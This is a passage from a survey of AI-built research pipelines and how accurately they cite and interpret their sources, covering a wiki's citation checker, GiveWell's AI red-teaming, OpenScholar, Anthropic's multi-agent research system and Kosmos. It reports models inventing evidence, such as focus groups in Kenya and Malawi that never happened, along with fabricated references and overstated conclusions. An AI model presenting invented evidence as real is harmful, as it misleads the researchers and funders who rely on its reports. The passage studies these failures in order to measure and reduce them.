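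Results vary a lot by type of record. On one page of the March listing, the checker had confirmed nine of about fifteen publications and three of about twenty personnel records, which were mostly for people at Brown University. The rest were partial or unverifiable, and the 95% figure excludes them.

A later copy of the same page, with checks from 18 May, showed 7,562 confirmed out of 10,239 records, or 74%, and an accuracy rate of 98%. Contradicted records had fallen from 384 to 141, but the total had also shrunk by 2,063, so someone may have corrected the wrong records or removed them. Dead links rose from 38 to 265. A record with a dead link counts as unverifiable and is left out of the accuracy rate, so a false record stops lowering the rate once its source goes offline.

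The way the database stores a fact can also lead to an "unverifiable" verdict. One record in the May listing gives an organisation's founders as two internal identification codes, which no outside source would contain even if it named both founders.

### What an automated check can establish

A language model with the full text of a source can search it for a number, name or date and point out a mismatch. It can do this for thousands of footnotes, more than any person would have time to read. The check of footnote 3 is useful in this way, and anyone can open the source to see whether the rate is there. An editor with a few free days could start with the 518 citations that the checker rated worst.

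However, the checker may not have the full text. Longterm Wiki's *Citation Content* lists the stored copies of sources with their sizes. The copy of the website for Guesstimate, a tool for estimating with uncertain numbers, is 11 bytes long, just enough for the word "Guesstimate". The copy for Squiggle, a programming language for similar estimates, is 333 bytes. The list shows both downloads as successful. A checker that compared a detailed claim with 11 bytes of text might call a true claim unsupported, or it might approve the claim by relying on its training data instead of the source.

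Nobody has published an error rate for the checker, and without one the 57% could be far off in either direction. Let *a* be the true share of accurate citations, *s* the share of accurate citations that the checker passes and *c* the share of faulty ones that it catches. The share it passes is then *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), and rearranging gives

*a* = (share passed + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

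If the checker is too strict, passing only 70% of accurate citations but catching 95% of faulty ones, a 57% pass rate means that 80% of the citations are accurate. If it is too lenient, passing 95% of accurate citations but catching only 70% of faulty ones, the same pass rate means that only 42% are accurate. These error rates are invented, but the audit doesn't rule out either case. The checker's objections to dates and bylines suggest that it is sometimes too strict. Whether it is too lenient is harder to judge, because someone would have to look for errors among the citations it passed.

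The checker's confidence levels do not solve this. A confidence of 85% would be informative if somebody had shown that the checker is right about 85% of the time when it reports that level. Running the same model again would show whether it is consistent, but the model could misread a source the same way twice.

People could estimate the missing error rates by checking a sample of citations by hand, as researchers have done for some search-based research systems. They would draw citations at random from each verdict and from the unchecked group, then read the original sources without knowing the model's verdict. Suppose they read 100 of the 1,990 citations marked accurate and found ten that the source did not support. The error rate among all 1,990 would probably be between 5 and 17%, so the wiki would contain roughly 110 to 350 bad citations that had passed the check. Reading 100 citations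 marked as minor issues would show how many had an error that would mislead someone and how many had only a wrong byline. At ten minutes each, 300 citations would take 50 hours. Two people should check some of the same citations independently, because they will not always agree on what is minor.

Even a perfect checker would not answer the last two of the four questions, because it would compare each sentence only with the source the wiki cites for it.

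### People who read the sources: Wiki Education

Ordinary Wikipedia provides a large example of human checking. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings in new editors, mostly through university courses, accounts for about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. For its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), staff used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to screen 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, and about half the staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing those by hand.

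They found that invented references were relatively rare. But more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that an article contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. A program that only checked whether each source exists would have passed most of these citations.

This result supports checking whether a source backs a claim separately from whether the source exists, but it gives no error rate for Longterm Wiki. The study counted articles, while the wiki's audit counts citations. The flagged articles came from people who had used chatbots to write for Wikipedia, in some cases years ago and on all sorts of subjects, rather than from a pipeline that downloads its sources. The study also didn't compare AI-written text with human-written text. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News objected that unsupported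 citations have always been rampant on Wikipedia and that the staff had examined only articles flagged as AI-written. That is a fair objection if the question is how much worse AI text is than human text. It matters less for deciding whether to trust a particular AI-written page, because the failure rate among the flagged articles was high regardless of the rate elsewhere.

A follow-up six months later, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), describes how the organisation now handles such text. It treats a flag from Pangram as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of AI use, and has no good way of knowing how much AI text Pangram misses. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the person who added it to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. Participants who can do this may restore the text. The share of student work that Pangram flags has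 fallen to just over 10% since these measures began in the autumn of 2025. Wiki Education advises people to use AI to find sources and comment on drafts but not to write the text itself, whereas Longterm Wiki's models write every page.

The rule about quoting a paragraph would also work in an agent pipeline. If the writer had to store the supporting passage with every footnote, a simple program could confirm that the passage appears in the source, and a person could judge the claim in a minute without reading the whole document. They would still have to watch for passages quoted out of context.

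Wiki Education is also looking for a way to check claims against sources automatically across Wikipedia, and Longterm Wiki already uses Haiku for this task. If Wiki Education's staff kept their verdicts on individual claims in the 178 articles, Gooen could run Longterm Wiki's checker on the same claims and see how often its verdicts matched those of people who had read the sources.

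## Small research pipelines built by individuals in the AI safety and effective altruism communities

Members of the AI safety and effective altruism communities built the three research pipelines described below, two of them for $300 or less. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the most effective ways of doing good.) None of the builders compared the output with a known answer, so the pipelines show what a small team of agents can produce but not how accurate the output is.

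### What members of Congress think about AI

For *What Washington says about AGI* (zroe1, 2026), a LessWrong user had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for public statements on AI by every current member of the US Congress. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member takes artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), how much they worry that AI threatens humanity's survival, and how much they focus on competition with China. The user plotted these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. A full run costs about $300, or less than 60 cents per member.

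How seriously members took AGI had no obvious link to their ideology. Most of those who worried most about human survival were Democrats, although the author thought the plot of that concern looked mostly like noise. Both parties talked a lot about China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

The quotations are the best-checked part. zroe1 checked every quotation in the post and many others in the data file, and reported very few hallucinations and at least one minor mistake. This counts as human review, but zroe1 didn't report how many quotations were checked, so the error rate is unknown.

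It is less clear whether the quotations support the scores. The post lists 21 members who take AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. It quotes Eric Burlison as saying that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could believe without expecting AGI. For Dan Crenshaw, it gives no quotation, only a note that he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The data file may hold better evidence for both, but the finding that AGI awareness is not partisan depends on many classifications like these.

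The China scale can also give the same score to members with very different records. GPT-4o was told to give 0 to a member who does not mention China or does not think it relevant, 50 to one for whom China is one motive among several, and 100 to one for whom it is the only motive. A member who has said almost nothing about AI can get the same 0 as one who has argued against the idea of a race. A member who brings up China in every speech but also worries about jobs belongs near 50. The author remarked on the plot's strange distribution, and having only three described points on the scale may partly explain it.

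zroe1 spot-checked some of GPT-4o's scores and called them reasonable but noisy, as scores from language models always are. Scoring the same file several times would measure the noise. If a member's score varied by 20 points between runs, a 10-point difference between two members could be due to noise alone.

A reader suggested having separate model instances check for hallucinations and missing data, and the author agreed that this would be good. Checking the quotations would be straightforward, since each should appear on a web page. Missing data would be harder to find. Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the plots leave them out. Some have presumably said little about AI, but others may have discussed it in local interviews that the search missed. A second search with a different model would give some idea of how many members were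 missed.

*I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the news outlet NOTUS's separate attempt at a similar survey, reported "strikingly partisan" results. The two surveys may not conflict, because feelings about AI in general differ from beliefs about AGI, and zroe1 also found some differences between the parties on survival and China. But a team that found only one of the surveys could mislead its reader, as could a team that found only one of the two sycophancy benchmarks that ranked Gemini so differently.

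### Critiques of GiveWell's research

GiveWell is a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, much of it to health programmes in poor countries. It sometimes "red teams" its research, deliberately looking for ways its conclusions could be wrong. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) describes GiveWell's attempt to have language models do this. One model wrote a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic literature. Another received the overview and GiveWell's report, generated 20 to 30 possible critiques, checked whether the report already covered them and selected about 15. GiveWell's researchers then decided which were worth pursuing.

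| Programme | Critiques generated | Worth pursuing | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | at least 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

In total, about 17 of at least 100 critiques were worth pursuing, which fits GiveWell's own estimate of 15%, and only six were new to its staff. GiveWell's informal impression was that the useful share had risen to about 30% by December 2025. The models also invented evidence. One raised a reasonable worry that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but supported it by citing focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. GiveWell also said that asking the AI to filter its own critiques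 did not help, and invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to try other methods.

One reader answered with a pipeline of seven prompts. In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (Tsondo, 2026), he argued that GiveWell had asked a single prompt to do too much with too much material. His pipeline, which runs on Claude, has six stages:

1. A decomposer divides the programme into separate threads.
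2. An investigator takes each thread, with a file listing what is in scope, which adjustments GiveWell already makes and what not to re-examine. It proposes critiques but does not supply the evidence for them.
3. A verifier searches for evidence and checks every citation and factual claim.
4. A quantifier runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how far each critique could move the cost-effectiveness estimate.
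5. A pair of agents challenges the critiques that remain.
6. A synthesizer writes up the survivors.

The investigators produced 31 critiques on water chlorination. The verifier passed 30 and the adversarial pair passed 28. Tsondo reported this as a "signal rate" of about 90%, compared with GiveWell's 15 to 30%. Tsondo also reported no hallucinations and an API cost of about $30.

GiveWell's rate is the share of critiques that its researchers thought worth pursuing, while Tsondo's is the share that his own agents let through. If GiveWell's researchers would have found nine of the 31 critiques useful, the pipeline could still have passed 28, and at most a third of those would have been useful. Tsondo acknowledged that such a high pass rate might mean the filters were too permissive. He later reported pass rates of 82% for seasonal malaria medicine and 100% for bed nets. GiveWell found that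 AI rarely raised anything about bed nets that its staff had not considered, so it is hard to believe that every critique of that programme deserved to pass.

The order of the stages may explain some of this. Keeping investigators from citing evidence is a sensible guard against invented references, but a verifier that starts from a plausible worry and looks for support will usually find a real paper. That paper shows that the problem exists somewhere, not that GiveWell has overlooked it or that it would change a grant. For example, one of the pipeline's four "critical" findings is chlorine's weakness against the parasite *Cryptosporidium*. GiveWell's own AI run had already raised this without a verified citation, and the water team did not include it among the four critiques worth pursuing. Only the team can say whether they had a good reason to pass over it, or whether the new version,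 which adds a source and a link to the spreadsheet, would persuade them.

One reader of the post asked whether GiveWell's write-up could have leaked into the analysis, and Tsondo replied that the verifier had not looked at GiveWell's material. But the pipeline's inputs included GiveWell's published AI output, so a critique that appears in both runs is not an independent discovery. Another reader pointed out that GiveWell's baseline used GPT while the new pipeline used Claude, so the better model might account for any improvement. Tsondo replied that any decent model would have done as well, but he offered no comparison. Testing this would require running each model once with the old prompt and once with the new pipeline, four runs in all, and having GiveWell's researchers judge the critiques without knowing which run produced them.

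Brendan Phillips of GiveWell sent a friendly reply but did not provide those judgements. He wrote that GiveWell had since built its own multi-agent system, which performed better than the published method. Most of its agents take on different red-teaming personas, and a few stages handle quality control. He asked how Tsondo chose his design and offered a call.

A later exchange produced a more useful reply. In *Three structural patterns*, Tsondo criticised eleven cost-effectiveness analyses by Ambitious Impact, an organisation that helps start new charities. He presented the criticisms as his own reading, not as output from the pipeline, and cited spreadsheet cells so that anyone could check them. The organisation's research director answered each point, saying that year-to-year changes in the method for estimating a charity's chance of success were deliberate, but that differences within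 one year were a real concern. The director called the point about inconsistent discounts for weak evidence "bang on" and said the organisation had already known about most of the problems. Unlike a pass rate, this reply lets readers see which criticisms were correct, which were new and which concerned a deliberate choice.

Of all this work, GiveWell's run on seasonal malaria medicine comes closest to checking the models against a known answer. While the models ran, a separate human team spent several weeks looking for faults in the programme's monitoring, implementation and costs. The models raised some of the same concerns about monitoring without seeing that team's work, which is good evidence that they can find real problems. However, GiveWell does not report what share of the human team's findings the models missed.

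### What carries over to alignment

The division of labour would transfer to alignment research with little change. An investigator reviewing claims about sycophancy could receive a file listing the benchmarks a paper used and the limitations it already states, which should prevent some irrelevant objections. Using separate agents to propose objections and look for evidence makes sense in any field, though controlled studies of AI critics provide better evidence than this pipeline on whether the objections are good.

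The quantifier is harder to adapt to alignment research. GiveWell has a spreadsheet that turns assumptions into an estimate, so an agent can change one number and see how the estimate changes. Few alignment arguments have anything similar. If a paper publishes its data, an agent could recompute a result with one benchmark left out, but there is no spreadsheet for calculating how much an objection should lower confidence in scalable oversight.

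Phillips found that AI red teaming at GiveWell worked best on subjects with a large literature that GiveWell had not yet studied closely, such as syphilis. It did badly on bed nets, which GiveWell knew well, and on malaria vaccines, which had little published research. This suggests that AI critiques will be more useful to a newcomer to a well-studied alignment topic than to a specialist working on a new theoretical question, where there is little literature and the specialist already knows it.

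### Generated papers and their scores

An automated research assistant called Liz Lemma writes new papers. Its developer gave it two papers, one on auctioning sponsored questions and one on incomplete contracts and AI alignment, and asked for work on chatbots whose advertising incentives conflict with their users' interests. About half an hour later, it returned four complete papers. The developer then gave it well-known alignment papers on topics such as debate and learning from human preferences, and it produced 18 more. A website lists the papers with automated review scores.

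One of the first four is about search assistants that choose between a query that informs the user better and one that earns more money. Let Δ*V* be the value the user loses if the assistant picks the profitable query, Δ*B* the extra revenue and *w* the weight the assistant puts on revenue. The paper's central result is that the assistant picks the profitable query when

Δ*V* ≤ *w*Δ*B*.

If an assistant maximises the user's value plus *w* times the company's revenue, it steers the user whenever the user's loss is less than *w* times the company's gain. For example, it does so if *w* is 0.5, the user loses 2 units of value and the company gains 5, because 2 is less than 2.5. The algebra is correct, but it mostly restates the assumption. It doesn't answer the questions that matter, which are whether real assistants behave this way and whether economists had already published the result.

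An automated score has the same limitation. It shows how one model rated the text against some criteria, and it may well separate complete papers from broken ones. One generated paper on debate has "2026-Scale Evidence" in its title, but a score based only on the paper cannot show whether anyone collected that evidence. A high score also does not mean much until somebody has compared a sample of scores with experts' opinions.

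Even a fairly good scorer would leave researchers with many bad papers to read. Suppose that 5 of 100 generated papers are worth a researcher's time, and that the scorer passes 80% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones. It would pass 4 good papers and 19 bad ones, so only about one in six of the recommended papers would be worth reading. These rates are invented, but the proportion will be low whenever good papers are rare and generating more costs almost nothing. The developer concedes that the papers contain faulty assumptions and conclusions that do not follow, and claims only that their expected value is above zero. Even if that is true of the papers themselves, it could be false once the time spent reading them is counted. As a remedy, the developer suggests a series of voters, annotators and a committee, who might be people or models. If they are all models, it is also unclear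 whether their verdicts can be trusted.

### Reports from agent foundations

Agent foundations is the part of alignment that tries to define notions such as agency and optimisation mathematically, and to work out what it would mean for an agent to be aligned. In March 2026, a LessWrong user asked in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* whether anyone was using AI for this work. A researcher who works with David Lorell replied that Lorell tried giving a language model something to do about once a day. According to the reply, the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. They occasionally combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, and they often wrote useful code. They were "almost always useless" for anything new, producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense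 together.

This is one team's impression, without a count of attempts or successes, but the team tried often and could judge the results. It also matches the experience at GiveWell, where Phillips called much the same thing "SuperGoogle" and found models much better at finding and summarising information than at original thought. Liz Lemma's scores are particularly vulnerable to text that sounds relevant but makes no sense, because a scorer that responds to the right vocabulary would rate it highly. Retrieval is safer because a mathematician can look up the theorem the model found and check that its conditions hold.

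The report is also getting old. When someone later asked on the same page whether Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol had changed anything, the team was still testing both models. It said they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but on new theory it said "Jury's still out". In October, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) presented new kinds of equilibrium for games in which a person's present and future selves fail to cooperate. Its author credited AI with substantial help on the mathematics, but was also working in a research programme with a human mentor, Richard Ngo. The post therefore shows that a person and a model can produce new theory together, but not that a pipeline could have done it alone.

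## Search-based research systems: Anthropic Research, OpenScholar and Kosmos

The developers of some larger research systems have tested them more thoroughly than the individuals above tested their pipelines. OpenScholar answers scientific questions from published papers, Kosmos combines papers with data analysis, and the Research feature in Anthropic's Claude sends several agents to search the web. None of the tests concerns alignment, so the results are only a rough guide to how well the systems would work on it.

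### How search grounding works and where it fails

All three systems use search grounding, which has six steps: forming queries, retrieving documents, ranking them, reading them, writing an answer and attaching citations. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps in detail for a system built mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For example, someone might ask such a system whether activation steering makes chatbots less sycophantic.

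The system first turns the question into search terms. OpenScholar uses a language model to generate keywords for Semantic Scholar, a database of papers that handles long questions badly. If the model searches for "steering reduces sycophancy", the results will probably lean towards papers that report a reduction.

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, split into blocks of 250 words. It represents each block as a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the 100 blocks nearest to the question. It then adds the ten most-cited papers for each keyword and ten results from a web search limited to academic sites. These rules would probably exclude the 2023 forum post on steering against sycophancy.

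A second model then reads the question and each block and scores the block's relevance. OpenScholar also gives some weight to citation counts and keeps at most three blocks from any one paper. For questions that need several papers, it passes only ten blocks to the model that writes the answer. An older, better-known paper could therefore displace a recent one showing that steering reduces accuracy when the user is right.

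Now suppose a different system searches the whole web and does find the forum post. The author tested a base model, not a chatbot, but the passage the system reads might describe the improvement after steering without naming the model. A writer that sees only this passage could write "Activation steering makes chatbots less sycophantic" and cite the post. A program that looked up the title would miss the error, because the post exists and its title even includes "reducing sycophancy".

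The order of writing and citing matters too. OpenScholar cites passages as it writes, then checks the draft and adds citations to claims that lack them. Anthropic's system gives the finished report to a separate agent, which adds the citations. An agent that adds citations afterwards starts from a claim and looks for support, as the verifier in Tsondo's pipeline does, so it may cite the closest passage for a wrong sentence when it should delete the sentence.

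### What retrieval fixed in OpenScholar

To see how often models invent references, Asai and colleagues had three models answer questions from memory and list the papers they relied on. The researchers then checked whether the titles existed.

| Model | Fabricated, computer science | Fabricated, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no retrieval | 78.1% | 96.6% |
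| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 78–90% for GPT-4o, but its table includes a figure of 94.8%, so an agent that read only the abstract would report the wrong range.

The zeros are not surprising. OpenScholar-8B, which uses a small model trained for the task, cites numbered passages that it has just received, so it has little opportunity to invent a paper. Whether the passages support its sentences is a separate matter, which Asai and colleagues measured with two quantities. Citation recall (*R*) is the share of statements needing a citation that have one that supports them. Citation precision (*P*) is the share of citations that support their statement and are needed there. The overall score combines them as

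F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is high only if both are high. On 100 computer science questions, OpenScholar-8B scored 47.9 out of 100, and OpenScholar with GPT-4o as the writer scored 39.5. GPT-4o without retrieval scored 0.1. Retrieval had therefore removed the fabricated papers but left many sentences without proper support. The scores are probably somewhat too low, because the test judges each sentence alone and a sentence may rely on a citation in the sentence next to it.

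Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. One was self-feedback, in which the model writes up to three sentences of criticism of its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises the draft.

| Part removed | Citation F1, OpenScholar-8B | Citation F1, OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 39.5 |
| Ranking by the second model | 28.2 | 22.9 |
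| Self-feedback | 50.2 | 31.0 |
| Final citation check | 44.0 | 30.6 |

Ranking mattered most for both versions. Self-feedback helped GPT-4o considerably, but the smaller model's citations were slightly better without it. Revision can also make a draft worse. When the researchers used the same process to create training data, the model that compared drafts rated the first one higher about 20% of the time, because the later one was over-edited or repetitive.

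Giving a model more passages did not always help either. Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but beyond ten both its correctness and its citations got worse. The version trained for OpenScholar could use up to 20 passages without this decline.

### What the experts preferred

PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 literature questions, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. Sixteen experts, most of whom had also written answers, then compared these answers with the models' answers. None of them judged a question of their own. The experts preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answer in 70.0% of comparisons, OpenScholar-8B in 50.8% and GPT-4o without retrieval in 31.9%.

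OpenScholar with GPT-4o wrote answers 2.4 times as long as the human ones, which could have impressed the judges. Asai and colleagues therefore shortened its answers for 50 questions to about the length of the human ones. The shortened answers still won or tied 75% of the time, so length alone does not explain the result.

But an expert's preference for a report is poor evidence that its citations are sound. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open many sources. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% gave coverage as a reason for the preference and only 9% gave citations. The GPT-4o version won against the human answers far more often than OpenScholar-8B did, but had a lower citation score on the same 108 questions (37.5 against 42.8).

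Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced in February that *Nature* had accepted the OpenScholar paper. The figures above come from the 2024 preprint, which tested a version of GPT-4o from May of that year. They are good evidence of what each step contributes, but not of how often a current system makes mistakes.

### Anthropic's system: more agents and more tokens

OpenScholar follows nearly the same steps for every question. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a more flexible design. A lead agent (the orchestrator) plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, in case the context fills up. It usually starts three to five searchers in parallel. Each searcher runs searches, judges the results and returns its findings, and the lead agent then decides whether to start more searchers. When the lead agent has enough material, it writes the report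 and passes it to the citation agent.

Anthropic found that each searcher needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. In early versions, the lead agent sometimes wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage". One searcher then studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 agents as searchers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic does not give the underlying scores, so this relative gain could mean a rise from 40 to 76 or from 10 to 19. In Anthropic's example, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its searchers and found the answers, while the single agent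 searched slowly in sequence and failed. This kind of question splits easily into independent parts, unlike the question of whether two papers mean the same thing by "sycophancy", which requires one agent to read both.

The team also used more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic thinks such teams succeed mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain is therefore not evidence that a team would beat a single agent that used the same number of tokens. A single agent may have trouble using that many, though, since everything it reads has to fit in one context.

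A language model graded the system's reports for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Anthropic published no citation-accuracy figure, so readers can't tell from the post how well the citation agent works. People who tried the system noticed a problem the automatic tests had missed: early agents kept choosing content farms (websites written to rank highly in search engines) over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped. A team reviewing the alignment literature would need such advice because that literature includes many blog and forum posts.

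Anthropic also recommends that searchers save some of their results as files and send the lead agent only a reference to them. The lead agent can then read the original notes, so qualifiers are less likely to be lost in repeated summaries.

### Citation support in 2026

Models have improved since these two accounts, but their citations still don't reliably support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026) tested 14 language models that write research reports with citations. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether the page supported the claim. The models consistently produced working links to relevant pages, but every provider's models scored lowest on supporting the claim.

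Accuracy also fell as the models searched more, though the links worked just as often and stayed just as relevant. This resembles what happened when Asai and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B too many passages. It need not contradict Anthropic's finding that spending more tokens improves results, because the two measured different things. BrowseComp tests whether a system finds a fact, while *Cited but Not Verified* measures whether a cited page supports a sentence. A system that reads 200 pages is more likely to find the right one, but it also has more pages to confuse. Dividing the pages among searchers might help, but Anthropic's comparison did not test this. *Cited but Not Verified* recommends that developers monitor citations inside the pipeline and favour understanding each source well over covering many.

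*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two earlier benchmarks that give approximate error rates. On DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks from 2025, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would contain 11 unsupported ones from Deep Research or three from Claude. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the lower scores on DRACO do not mean that research tools got worse. DRBench also assumes that the cited web address can be opened, so it does not measure how often systems cite pages that never existed.

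These studies are more recent than OpenScholar's, but they also cover general research questions, and newer models may do better. A researcher who receives a cited report on alignment should still expect some citations to fail.

### How Kosmos works

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether a system's conclusions are as reliable as the findings they are based on, because experts scored the two separately. The Kosmos system comes from Edison Scientific, where many of the paper's authors work.

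A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and the system works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks in parallel. Literature agents search for and read papers, while data-analysis agents write and run code on the dataset. Kosmos stores summaries of their results in a shared, structured record called a "world model", which it uses to choose the tasks for the next cycle. At the end, it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind an analysis.

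An average Kosmos run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, and the literature agents read about 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper, so one person would need 375 hours to read them all. Human reviewers can realistically check only a sample of what such a system produces.

### The audit of 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, the scientific literature, or an interpretation connecting the two, which they also call synthesis. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted.

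| Type of statement | Accurate | Count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

Only these counts fit the percentages and the total of 102. The intervals treat the statements as independent, but statements from one report can share a mistake, so the intervals may be too narrow.

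The synthesis statements were much less accurate than the others, but the audit included only 19 of them. If synthesis and literature statements were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one between them would appear by chance about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.10). The evidence for a difference is stronger when synthesis statements are compared with the literature and data-analysis statements combined (p ≈ 0.02). Kosmos is therefore probably worse at interpreting results than at reporting them, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

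The experts tried to reproduce data-analysis results with their own code. For literature statements, they searched for evidence themselves, without looking at the paper Kosmos had cited. The 82.1% is therefore the share of literature statements they judged true, not the share supported by their citations. A true statement would pass even if the cited paper was irrelevant or contradicted it.

For synthesis, the experts read a summary of the relevant findings, assumed that it was correct and judged whether the interpretation followed from it. This made the task easier for Kosmos in one respect, since an interpretation could pass even if it rested on a false finding. Suppose that an interpretation depends on one data result and one literature claim, and that errors occur independently at the rates in the audit. The chance that all three are right would be

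0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 ≈ 0.41.

This is only an illustration, since errors are unlikely to be fully independent. But it suggests that before relying on a conclusion, readers should check the findings it is based on as well as the reasoning.

However, whether an inference is reasonable is more a matter of opinion than whether a correlation can be reproduced, and some of the "refuted" interpretations may only have been doubtful. For example, in one class of brain membrane lipids, the share containing polyunsaturated fats was 31.0% in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that researchers had kept warm. Kosmos took this as a sign that the brain adapts its membranes to the cold. An expert objected that the difference might be too small to matter, and that untreated mice fell in between at 30.6%. The expert also wrote that there was not enough information to decide, which sounds closer to "unsure" than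 "refuted". Experts could initially choose "unsure", but if the problem lay in the statement, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

### Why interpretation is harder

The refuted statements were wrong for different reasons. In one data analysis, the agent apparently mixed up the values for some mice and reported a strong correlation that disappeared when an expert redid the calculation. Someone with the data and code can check for this kind of mistake.

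One refuted literature statement from Kosmos was about carnosine, a molecule found in muscle and brain. Kosmos correctly wrote that carnosine binds certain metals. In the same sentence, it wrote that carnosine has a specialised role at the cell membrane and removes "non-aldehyde" products of fat breakdown, whereas the expert knew carnosine to be important mainly for removing aldehydes. A checker that looked only for carnosine and metals in a source would probably pass the sentence, even though two of its claims lack support.

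Kosmos can draw too strong a conclusion even when the papers and measurements it uses are accurate. In another part of the work on cooled mice, it found changes in the chemical building blocks of DNA and RNA that suggested the brain was recycling old ones. Its literature agent found papers describing recycling as a way to save energy in the cold. Kosmos then tested whether the brain might instead be making new building blocks, found no strong correlation with the raw materials for them and ruled this out. But the dataset recorded the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it, and Mitchener and colleagues conclude that the data could not settle the question.

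Other evaluators also noticed that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They argue that Kosmos is valuable because it explores widely enough to turn up true and interesting findings, even if it is not always right. That is reasonable if a specialist checks the findings afterwards, but checking takes time. An average report contains three or four main findings with about 25 claims each, so at the overall error rate in the audit, 15 to 20 claims in a report would be wrong. The researchers know of no automated method that reliably identifies them.

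### What carries over to an alignment review

The Kosmos reports come from data-rich sciences such as biology and materials science, and their syntheses mostly connect a dataset with the literature. A synthesis in an alignment review usually connects several papers, which may define terms differently and test different models. This could make accurate synthesis even harder, but nobody has repeated the audit on alignment reports to check.

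Such an audit would be feasible. Specialists could draw statements at random from several reports, check the literature claims against the cited papers, and judge the syntheses after reading the papers themselves rather than a summary they must assume is correct. They would need about 56 statements of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 82% and 58%, or more if errors cluster within reports. Kosmos's audit had 28 literature statements and 19 syntheses.

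## Dividing a literature review among agents: LiRA, ReviewPilot and PARIS

LiRA, ReviewPilot and PARIS divide a literature review by stage, with separate agents for tasks such as outlining, screening papers and writing. Anthropic's research system instead divides its work by topic, so each searcher does the same job on a different sub-question. LiRA concentrates on the writing, while ReviewPilot and PARIS also record how they chose their papers. The developers tested all three systems on fields from epidemiology to education, but not on alignment.

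### One review's path through LiRA

LiRA (Literature Review Agents), from two universities and the publisher Elsevier, uses four agents, all running on GPT-4o mini (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025). Suppose someone gives them 70 papers on sycophancy.

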